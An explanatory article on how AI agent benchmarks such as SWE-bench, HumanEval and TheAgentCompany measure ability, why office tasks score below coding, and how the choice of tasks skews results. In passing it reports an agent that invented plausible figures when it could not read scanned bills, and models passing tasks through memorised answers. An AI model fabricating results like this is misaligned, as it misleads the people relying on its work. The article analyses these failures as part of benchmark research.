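# Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI agents, and how the choice of benchmark tasks distorts measured ability

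## What does it mean for a task to be hard for a person or hard for a machine?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a chat program. Researchers and developers measure agents' ability by giving them sets of tasks, many of which are programming problems because software can check code automatically. In 2024 and 2025, researchers who extended the tests to office work found that agents did better at software engineering than at some clerical tasks that people consider simpler. How surprising this is depends on what "simpler" means, and in everyday use people don't separate the word's several meanings.

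### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

The language model is one part of an agent. It takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or sometimes the harness), gives it instructions, tools and memory. If the model writes a command to list the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. A minimal scaffold offers only a terminal.

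A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, used to compare AI systems. One task in the benchmark SWE-bench concerns Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, which used to accept usernames ending in an invisible line break. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of Django's code from before the repair. It has to find the rule that checks usernames and correct it by changing one symbol in each of two patterns. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of hidden tests then decide the result. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passes on the old code and must still pass after the repair, to show that nothing else broke. The agent fails the task if it fails any test.

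### Two coding benchmarks and where they stand

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the older of the two best-known coding benchmarks. It has 164 short Python problems. Each gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the answer by running it, since many different programs can be correct. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. HumanEval does not test agents in the present sense, because the model writes one answer without tools.

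Scores on HumanEval are now too close to the maximum to separate strong models from each other. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies of AI-written code, lists it among the benchmarks that saturated early. Researchers still use it for base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants, but these models may have seen the test problems in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a score of 100% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. When the researchers let the model run on after its answer, it wrote out further problems from the test with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. Across the runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval. With every reproduced problem marked wrong, its score falls to 3.66%. The model could perhaps have solved some of those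 problems without having seen them, so the corrected score may be too low, and neither figure is a good estimate of its skill.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on whole software projects instead of isolated functions. The researchers collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the change the project's developers made to resolve it. They started from about 90,000 proposed changes and kept those that resolved an issue, altered the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' solution edited about 33 lines on average. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

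Some of the original tasks were unfair because their tests rejected correct repairs or their descriptions left out what the tests required. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version. Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 97.0% on the final leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), dated September 1, 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

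A score of 97% is also higher than it should be. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 tasks that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently. It judged 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible. A system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have passed some by guessing what the hidden tests required. Another likely cause is that it saw some of the tasks during training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or specific wording from the problem statement, for certain tasks.

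Developers dropped SWE-bench Verified at different times. A June comparison by R&D World (2026) shows Anthropic still reporting a score, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, but gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the autumn, the main tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed newer coding tests, including FrontierCode, and neither HumanEval nor any version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the successor OpenAI had recommended in February, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement of the benchmark.

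### Four measures of human difficulty

When people call a task hard they may mean any of four things, and studies of AI agents use all of them.

*Perceived difficulty* is how hard people judge a task to be, often based on the training or qualifications it seems to need. It requires no measurement. People who say that agents fail at easy work usually mean easy in this sense.

*Human time* is how long a competent person takes to do a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals for the evaluation organisation METR. They used the results to calculate an AI system's time horizon, which is the human time of tasks the system completes with a 50% success rate. Human time can differ from how hard a task seems. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes and writing a script to convert data from one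 format to another took 56, though most people would probably have expected the repair to take longer. Human time also depends on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

*Human success rate* is the share of people who complete the task. In the same study, 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks succeeded, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones did. Since Kwa and colleagues calculated human time from successful attempts only, a task that half of the professionals fail can still have a modest time rating.

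*Price or wage* is what a buyer pays for the job or what the worker earns. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 freelance programming jobs, records real payments. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the number of workers in an occupation by the median salary to decide which kinds of work to simulate. Pay reflects the supply of workers and their bargaining power as well as difficulty, so it is a better guide to a task's economic value than to its difficulty.

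The four measures can rank the same two tasks differently. Suppose a clerk has to enter and reconcile 300 paper receipts, where one wrong entry counts as failure, and a programmer has to fix the Django bug described above. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Receipts | Django bug | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived difficulty | Low, no special training | High, needs programming | Bug |
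| Human time | 6 hours | 30 minutes | Receipts |
| Human success rate | 60% | 90% | Receipts |
| Hourly wage | $25 | $80 | Bug |
| Price of the whole job | $150 | $40 | Receipts |

If an agent repaired the bug but made a mistake in the receipts, the task it failed would be the easy one by perceived difficulty and hourly wage, but the hard one by the other measures.

### Machine difficulty

Machine difficulty is defined more narrowly, as the share of attempts at a task that a given AI system fails at a given date. Three functions from HumanEval show how far this can differ from human difficulty. A working programmer could probably write any of them within minutes. Chen and colleagues found that Codex failed in 10% of attempts to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, 83% for one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and 99.5% for one that decodes text that another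 function has scrambled in groups of three letters.

A task is also harder for an agent that may submit only once than for one that can try repeatedly and keep whatever works. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, but for 70.2% of the problems at least one of 100 attempts passed.

A failure rate depends on both the model and its scaffold. In Vals AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a scaffold with only a terminal and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A more elaborate scaffold can also help. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with a terminal-only scaffold and 52.1% in Codex. Part of such a difference may come from how much work the system does before it stops. In the Vals AI runs, GPT-5.5 spent about seven minutes on each task with the simple scaffold and less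 than two in Codex.

A claim that a task "is hard for AI" is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the scaffold and the date. In 2023, Claude 2 was given files chosen by a search program and had to write its fix in one attempt, whereas the agents of 2026 explore the code and run commands. The rise from 1.96% to 97% reflects better models, better scaffolds, an easier selection of tasks and some exposure to the answers.

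### Why the task mix is part of the score

Benchmarks usually report one overall figure. That figure is a weighted average of the success rates on the different kinds of task:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here S is the overall score, each w is the share of tasks of one kind, and each p is the system's success rate on that kind. The shares add up to 1 and make up the task mix, which the benchmark's builders choose directly or through the way they collect tasks.

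Vals AI groups its results by engineers' estimates of how long each task would take a person, so readers can follow the calculation for two models in the same scaffold.

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 38.8% | 92% | 84% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52.2% | 81% | 77% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8.4% | 50% | 76% |
| Over 4 hours | 0.6% | 67% | 67% |
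| Overall score | | 82.6% | 79.6% |

For GPT-5.5 the sum is 0.388 × 92 + 0.522 × 81 + 0.084 × 50 + 0.006 × 67, or 82.6. It leads by three points because nine tenths of the benchmark consists of tasks of up to an hour. If the shares of the shortest tasks and of the one-to-four-hour tasks changed places, GPT-5.5 would score 69.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 would score 77.1%. The order of the two models would reverse without any change in what either can do. (The one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, so the gap between 50% and 76% amounts to 11 tasks and could be smaller on a larger sample.)

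The same arithmetic applies when tasks are grouped by occupation or activity instead of length. An agent that completes 90% of programming tasks and 30% of clerical tasks scores 78% on a benchmark with four programming tasks for every clerical one, and 42% if the proportions are reversed. Both scores are correct, but neither shows how much of a real office's work the agent could do unless the office has a similar mix of tasks.

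One question, about the success rates, is whether a task's difficulty for people, by any of the four measures, predicts how often an agent will fail it. If it does, results on tested tasks can serve as a guide to untested ones. The other question, about the shares, is whether the tasks in benchmarks resemble the work people do.

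## Where was the gap between human and machine difficulty observed?

Xu and colleagues gave this gap its name in their study of TheAgentCompany, a benchmark they released in December 2024. It simulates a small software firm and tests agents on the work of its programmers, project managers, finance department and office staff. The researchers added newer models in 2025, and the final version, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks. Its success rate was much higher in software than in administration or finance, and Xu and colleagues concluded that what seems hard to people differs from what is hard for agents.

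### A simulated software company

The imaginary firm makes databases, a search engine and AI software. Its staff share four internal websites, all built from open-source programs so that other researchers can run identical copies. GitLab holds the code and technical documents, ownCloud holds office files, Plane tracks projects, and RocketChat carries messages. The agent also has its own computer with a terminal, a code editor and a browser.

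Seventeen simulated colleagues work at the firm, each with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes their replies. In one task the agent has to arrange a meeting between two of them by messaging both to find out when they are free. One is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and the other only on Thursday.

The researchers wrote the 175 tasks themselves, drawing on their own working experience, lists produced by language models, and O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on the tasks over two months. Ten of them were working software engineers, who contributed to the 69 software tasks. For the 56 tasks in administration, human resources and finance, the team worked with two senior office professionals.

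Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. A program usually awards the points, for example by checking that a file exists or that a message reached the right person. In 51 tasks a language model helps to judge the result against criteria or a reference answer written in advance. The task counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also report a partial score:

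partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 for a completed task, otherwise 0)

The second half of the formula heavily penalizes unfinished work. An agent that earns half the points scores 25%, and one that misses a single point scores below 50%.

### A tax form and a database server

In one of the finance tasks, the agent has to fill in Section B of Form 6765, on which US companies claim a tax credit for research spending. Section B uses a simplified method of calculating the credit. The agent needs the company's accounts from ownCloud and a file of research wages from its own computer. It also has to consult the official instructions, ask the finance director, David Wong, about anything ambiguous and save the completed form as a PDF. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for contacting Wong about the two ambiguous ones. An agent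 that earns only the three points for contacting Wong gets a partial score of 0.5 × 3/8, or about 19%.

One of the software tasks is to set up JanusGraph, a database program. The agent earns one point for copying the code from GitLab, three for building a working program from it and two for starting a server that answers web requests. The build is worth the most because the agent has to change a configuration file to skip Docker, a tool for packaging software. If the agent builds the program but can't start the server, it gets 4 of the 6 points and a partial score of 33%.

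Most people would need training to begin the JanusGraph task, whereas the tax form appears to need mainly care and patience. An agent can do nearly all of the JanusGraph task by typing commands in a terminal, but for the tax form it has to find a file on an office website, hold a conversation and fill in a PDF.

### Results by kind of work

Xu and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands, completed 53 of the 175 tasks. OpenHands is an open-source scaffold with a terminal, a Python interpreter and a browser that presents web pages as text.

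| Kind of work | Tasks | Completed | Success rate | 95% interval | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 11 | 39.3% | 24–58% | 66% |
| Software | 69 | 26 | 37.7% | 27–49% | 52% |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 | 34.5% | 20–53% | 55% |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 4–40% | 26% |
| Administration | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 4–38% | 25% |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 2–47% | 28% |
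| Finance | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 1–35% | 35% |
| All | 175 | 53 | 30.3% | 24–37% | 48% |

Xu and colleagues report the numbers of tasks, the success rates and the partial scores, and the other columns are calculated from these. The Wilson intervals show the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with each count, assuming the tasks are a random sample of similar work. The last column is the average share of checkpoint points earned, whether or not the agent finished the task.

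Xu and colleagues single out administration and finance tasks, which involve making spreadsheets, collecting information from several people or reading scanned images. They consider these tasks conceptually easier for people than software engineering, because software jobs usually have a higher barrier to entry and require more prior knowledge. This is their judgement of perceived difficulty, and the study did not ask anyone to rate the tasks.

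It also did not measure human performance. People completed every task during development to make sure it was possible, but the researchers did not collect data on how well they did, citing the cost of recruiting enough qualified workers for tasks that can take from 10 minutes to several hours. Some administrative and human resources tasks also contain deliberate traps that could catch human testers as well as models, so some of the apparently simple work may be harder for people than it looks.

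*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired professionals, three for each of 16 tasks, with four agent set-ups given the same tasks. Some of the tasks came from TheAgentCompany, and the researchers wrote others to cover work such as writing and design. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than those of the people. In one task, people easily copied figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, but an agent that could not read the images invented plausible numbers.

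That is good evidence that agents fail at some work people do easily. It does not establish that office work is easier for people than software engineering, because Wang and colleagues chose workers with experience relevant to each task. A programmer may find programming as easy as a bookkeeper finds bookkeeping. To rank the two kinds of work by human difficulty, researchers would need success rates or completion times for each, from people with comparable experience in their own fields.

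### How well the counts support the pattern

Agents were not uniformly worse at office work than at software. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 21 of the 57 project management and human resources tasks, or 36.8%, almost the same as its 37.7% in software. In 9 of the 13 combinations, including the five with the highest overall success rates, the success rate was higher in project management than in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, completed 42.9% of the project management tasks and 30.4% of the software tasks.

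Data science doesn't fit the pattern, because few people would call it easy and the agents also did poorly at it. It requires programming and statistics, and about as much training as software work, yet the agents' success rate was near the bottom of the groups, about the same as in administration.

Some of the data science failures may be grading mistakes. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests that the UK government hosts, has re-implemented ten of the tasks, and its documentation reports that many of the original grading programs have faults. In one data science task with numerical answers, the program can reject a correct answer over a small formatting difference. The documentation also describes an exam-marking task in which the grader checks for results that the instructions never mention. With only 14 data science tasks, one wrongly failed answer lowers the success rate by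 about seven percentage points.

The other low-scoring groups are just as small. Finance has one success in 12 tasks, and one more would have doubled its rate to 16.7%. Its interval runs from 1% to 35% and overlaps with the interval for software, which begins at 27%. The finance result alone is therefore compatible with anything from almost complete failure to a rate close to software's.

Combining administration, finance and data science gives a firmer answer. The agent completed 5 of these 41 tasks, or 12.2%, with an interval of 5% to 26%, which lies just below the interval for software. The success rate for software was 25 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 9 to 39 points. If the underlying rates were the same, a difference at least this unlikely would occur in about 0.4% of such comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

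That figure is too favourable, because the three named groups with the lowest results were chosen after the results were known. A fairer test uses only administration and finance, the two groups that Xu and colleagues describe as easier for people. The agent completed 3 of the 27 tasks in those groups (11.1%), and the corresponding chance is about 1.3%. The gap with software is probably real for this set of tasks, though its size is very uncertain.

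The broader claim that agents do better at software than at the rest of a firm's work has weaker support. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 27 of 106 tasks outside software, or 25.5%, which is 12 points lower than its rate on software tasks. The interval for that difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the other work to 26 points in favour of software.

Other models had similar trouble with the three weak groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4 of their 41 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 3. These results make it less likely that Gemini 2.5 Pro was merely unlucky. But all the models attempted the same tasks, so testing more models wouldn't reveal whether the finance tasks, for example, are unusually hard for finance work.

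The strict definition of success may explain part of the gap in finance, but not in administration. An agent has more chances to lose a point on a long task with many checkpoints, so it could do much of the work and still fail. Measured by points earned, finance (35%) comes closer to software (52%), while administration (25%) stays about as far behind as under the strict definition. On the tasks it failed, the agent earned about 29% of the points in finance, 24% in software and 13% in administration.

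### The effect of ownCloud

Xu and colleagues also grouped the results by the websites that each task requires. Many tasks need more than one, so the groups overlap.

| Website | Used for | Tasks | Success rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Project tracking | 17 | 41.2% |
| GitLab | Code and technical documents | 71 | 33.8% |
| RocketChat | Messages | 79 | 29.1% |
| ownCloud | Office files | 70 | 12.9% |

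The agent completed 9 of the 70 tasks that require ownCloud (12.9%), and therefore 44 of the other 105 (41.9%). This 29-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between software and the three weak groups.

The type of work and the website are hard to separate because administrators and accountants work with office files. Suppose all 41 tasks in administration, finance and data science required ownCloud. Those tasks would account for 5 of the 9 ownCloud successes, and the other 29 ownCloud tasks for 4. The success rates on ownCloud would then be 12.2% for the weak groups and 13.8% for the rest, so ownCloud could account for the whole gap between professions. This is the extreme case, and the published totals don't show how many of the 41 tasks actually required ownCloud. Still, the category results alone are not enough to separate difficulty with finance from difficulty with one website's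 file viewer and menus.

All ten tasks in Inspect Evals involve ownCloud, so they offer a small direct check. The Inspect Evals documentation includes results from the original benchmark's leaderboard for an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent completed only one of the ten tasks, a database query exercise from the data science group. It failed all three tasks labeled as software and all three from human resources. Ten tasks are far too few to estimate a rate, but software tasks had no visible advantage when they involved ownCloud.

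The labels are also less clear than they appear in the table of results. In one of those three software tasks, the agent earned none of the five points for copying a table from a PDF into a spreadsheet, which most people would call clerical work.

A stronger test is to change the tools and keep the model. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) modified OpenHands so that the model could see screenshots of web pages, open more kinds of file and search the web. They also regularly prompted it to plan. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate on TheAgentCompany rose from 26.3% to 30.9%, a gain of eight tasks. On a set of coding problems from visual web software, the same changes made almost no difference (31.7% before and 31.3% after). The agent still often got stuck in ownCloud. When asked to find a survey of employees' favourite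 drinks there, it looped without finding the file.

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 175 tasks so that, instead of using a browser, agents could operate each service through direct commands, such as one that sends a message or downloads a file. For ownCloud, 11 simple file operations replaced the web pages, and the agents edited the downloaded spreadsheets and presentations with Python. The table compares the browser with two ways of supplying the commands.

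| Model | Browser | Agent searches for commands | Commands chosen for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |

The last column overstates the benefit of a better interface, because a short list of the right commands is also a hint about how to do the task. The middle column avoids this problem, since the agent had to search a catalogue of more than 18,000 commands. Three of the four models still gained about 5 to 14 percentage points over the browser. o3 was well behind Claude Sonnet 4 with a browser but came within three points of it with the catalogue.

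Newer models remain sensitive to the interface. *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026) ran TheAgentCompany with five different sets of tools. GPT-5.5 completed 24.1% of the tasks with the least successful set and almost twice as many, 47.7%, with each of the best two. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2025, because GPT-5 now plays the simulated colleagues. They are also averages over all kinds of work, so they don't show whether administration and finance have caught up with software.

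### The proposed explanation

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents did better at software tasks. Developers have concentrated on coding, partly because prominent benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench measure it. There is also a lot of public code and discussion of software to train on, while administrative and financial records are usually private. They offer this as a hypothesis about part of the cause, and also point to more immediate difficulties such as handling documents and complicated websites.

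The argument about private data fits some of the results better than others. The agents scored low in data science, although public code for analysing data is plentiful. Faulty grading and ownCloud may have lowered that score, so it is not strong evidence against the argument. The agents also did about as well in human resources and project management as in software, which is harder to reconcile with the argument because personnel files and internal project plans are private too. The argument could still hold if those tasks depended on general skills, such as writing messages and following a procedure, which models can learn from public text.

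TheAgentCompany can't settle the question because it compares finished models and didn't vary their training data or the skills their developers chose to improve. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of office material and compare their results with the same tools. The claim about benchmarks is easier to check because most of their tasks are public, so researchers can count how many come from each kind of work.

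## What kinds of work do agent benchmarks contain?

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Computing was far more common in the benchmarks than in the economy, while tasks from management, law and engineering were rare. Computing is overrepresented under every way of counting that the published figures allow, but the size of the excess varies a great deal with the method.

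### How a task gets its labels

Benchmarks and job descriptions use different language for the same kind of work. A benchmark task may be "implement bubble sort", while the O\*NET entry includes writing and maintaining programs that track inventory or control equipment. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, this is why Wang and colleagues needed a language model to translate between the two.

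The researchers built two sets of labels from O\*NET. The first divides 23 job families, such as management or legal work, into occupations and then into the tasks of each occupation. For example, the business and financial operations family includes accountants, whose tasks include preparing adjusting journal entries. O\*NET lists 1,016 occupational titles and has detailed data on 923 of them, and Wang and colleagues count 743 that involve computer use. The second set contains 41 activities that occur in many occupations, such as "getting information" and "working with computers", grouped under four headings: information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output. The researchers call the job families "domains" and the activities "skills".

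Because labelling all 72,342 tasks would have been expensive, Wang and colleagues sampled each benchmark in batches of five tasks, with a rule to stop once new batches added almost no new categories. In practice, they used every task from the 18 benchmarks with up to 300 tasks, and exactly 300 tasks from 22 of the 25 larger ones. The full sample contained 10,288 tasks.

GPT-5 then received each task's instructions and the full list of labels, and picked every label that applied. For example, it placed a task that involves checking how a company has categorised its expenses in two job families, "business and financial operations" and "office and administrative support". Most tasks (77.1%) belonged to more than one domain, and about a third needed four or more skills. The model found no valid domain for 8.8% of tasks and no valid skill for 4.5%.

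Two people checked the labels on 90 randomly chosen tasks. Their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix describes the check differently, with three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. These figures may be somewhat high because the reviewers could see the model's labels and may have accepted plausible ones they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Most disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, a task to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

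An error rate of about 10% is too small to explain the excess of computing work, but it could distort the shares of the rarest families. Legal work received only about 58 labels, so a few dozen mistakes would change its share considerably.

### Job families and activities

The study reports shares of 19,179 "examples", which is more than the number of sampled tasks, so the total evidently counts labels, and a task in two families counts twice. The table compares these label shares with the shares of US employment in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*.

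| Job family | Labels | Share of labels | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| Management | 676 | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | about 134 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Legal | about 58 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The first three counts come from the study's chart, as the DeepLearning.AI article reports it. The management count conflicts with the study's text, which gives a share of 1.4%, but management is scarce by either figure.

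Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6% of employment, more than twice the official share, and do not explain the difference. Their chart shows 5.2 million computing workers, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*. That is 3.4% of the 154 million jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), a survey that leaves out the self-employed. It is 7.6% of about 68 million, so the researchers may have used a narrower base, such as computer-based work only. The official share was still 3.4% a year later, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), and using it makes the mismatch between benchmarks and employment larger than the study suggests.

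Employment figures also include cooks, drivers and cleaners, whose work a software agent mostly cannot do. The nine most clearly physical groups in the official table, which include food preparation and personal care, account for 41.4% of jobs. Without them, computing makes up 5.8% of jobs, still far below 45%.

Management can be compared with computing more directly. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify each O\*NET task description as digital or physical, and it classified 88% of management work as digital, along with 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering. This measure is rough because it counts task descriptions, not working hours. Applied to 11 million managers, though, it gives digital work equivalent to that of about 9.7 million people, nearly twice the entire computing workforce. Computing still received almost 13 times as many labels as management.

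Office and administrative support, by contrast, has a larger share of the labels than of employment, so by this count the benchmarks do not neglect clerical work. If agents are bad at office chores, a general lack of office tasks in benchmarks is not enough to explain it. But the labels don't show how demanding or realistic those tasks are, or how much attention developers pay to them.

Among the 41 activities, "working with computers" and "getting information" dominate. The Decoder reports that 6,840 tasks, two thirds of the sample, involve working with computers. Few tasks cover activities that involve other people, and some of these activities, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have no tasks at all.

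Wang and colleagues add that the two dominant activities account for only 3.1% ("getting information") and 2.4% ("working with computers") of employment. These percentages are easy to misread. To obtain them, the researchers weighted each occupation's workers by how important O\*NET rates an activity in that job. They warn that the results do not represent the number of people who perform it. If all 41 activities were equally important, each would have a share of 2.4%. "Working with computers" is therefore about average, and "getting information" is above average. The Decoder's summary, that agents cover less than 5% of the skills workers need, is wrong. (The two shares also add up to 5.5%, although the study gives their total as under 5%.)

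### How far single benchmarks reach

Wang and colleagues also calculated each benchmark's coverage, the percentage of job families or activities that include at least one of its sampled tasks. GDPval, in the table below, is OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues used 220 of its 1,320 tasks.

| Benchmark | Job families, of 23 | Activities, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
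| SWE-bench | 3 (13.0%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| TheAgentCompany | 7 (30.4%) | 23 (56.1%) |
| GDPval | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |

TheAgentCompany has fewer tasks than SWE-bench but covers more than three times as many activities, as one would expect from a benchmark that includes messages, meetings and office files as well as code.

Coverage counts a job family the same whether a benchmark has one task from it or a hundred. A benchmark with 290 programming tasks and one task from each of ten other job families would cover 11 of the 23 families, as many as GDPval, even though 97% of its tasks would be programming. Coverage therefore shows which shares in the formula for the overall score are above zero, but not how large they are. GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, also covers 11 families. Its questions span many subjects, but answering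 a question about a field is different from doing a job in it.

Measured coverage also depends on the rule for assigning labels. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks, including many that do not test agents, into the same 41 activities. Only 24 of the activities had any benchmark, and the other 17 were physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues found coverage of 35 activities with less than a tenth as many benchmarks. This is probably partly because Hudson assigned each benchmark according to what it mainly measures, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study GPT-5 listed every activity relevant to each task, so an activity could count as covered even if it was only a small part of a few tasks.

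A label can also make a benchmark seem more representative of an occupation than it is. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a benchmark may carry an occupation's name but sample only a small part of its work. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether an agent can resolve a reported issue, but not whether it can review the change or deploy it. The same action can also belong to different jobs with different standards of success. Compiling a table of figures from several reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit.

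For some benchmarks, the sample of tasks is too small to show the range of work they cover. Wang and colleagues mapped only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, and found that they covered five job families. The full index has 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work, according to Scale AI, one of its developers, so it probably covers more job families than that.

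New benchmarks can also change the smaller shares quickly. Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) of the data company Mercor released APEX-Agents, which is not among the 43 benchmarks and has 105 tasks in each of law, investment banking and management consulting. If each task received one label, adding all 315 would raise the legal share from 0.3% to about 0.8%, which is law's share of employment.

### How much of the total is software?

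The 45% figure for programming is a share of labels, not of benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks themselves into types, with eight under software engineering, and their figures allow several other estimates of programming's share.

| What is counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering benchmarks | 8 of 43 | 19% |
| All tasks in those benchmarks | 24,500 of 72,342 | 34% |
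| Sampled tasks from those benchmarks | 2,572 of 10,288 | 25% |
| Domain labels in computing | 8,622 of 19,179 | 45% |
| Sampled tasks with a computing label | 8,622 of 10,288 | 84% |

The last row follows from the study's definition, which counts a task once in each family it belongs to. If the researchers applied that definition consistently, the software benchmarks supplied at most 2,572 of the computing labels, and at least 6,050, or 70%, came from other types of benchmarks, such as web navigation, office work and science. Some of those tasks require programming, particularly in science, but others may have received the label because the agent does them on a computer. The label count alone therefore isn't enough to support the study's description of the computing domain as "mainly programming tasks".

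The second row depends heavily on one benchmark, ColBench, which Wang and colleagues class as software engineering. It has 20,020 of the 72,342 tasks, more than a quarter. Sampling reduced it to 860 and kept it from dominating the results, but the limit of about 300 tasks also gave equal weight to SWE-bench and SPA-Bench, a test of smartphone agents, at 300 tasks each. Developers have paid far more attention to SWE-bench and its successors than to SPA-Bench, so a count weighted by influence would probably give software a larger share.

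Even the lowest figure in the table, 19%, is more than five times computing's share of US jobs. This is firm evidence that software is overrepresented, though the evidence for any particular ratio is much weaker.

### The claim that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labour market

The Decoder reported in a headline that agent benchmarks ignore 92% of the US labour market. The number appears to come from the researchers' project website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, where they write that benchmarks focus on programming "while 92.4% of human employment lies elsewhere". That figure is 100% minus the 7.6% of employment that Wang and colleagues give for computing, so it measures how many people work outside computing, not how much work the benchmarks leave out.

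Job families other than computing account for 55% of the labels. These labels are spread unevenly over 12 families, and the remaining ten families have none. Benchmarks still test computing far more than its share of jobs would justify, and they hardly test some other largely digital professions.

The task mix can also be judged against what people currently use agents for, rather than against employment. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took with tools through the company's public API. By that standard, the large share of software tasks in benchmarks is not surprising, though people may use agents for software partly because developers have made agents good at it.

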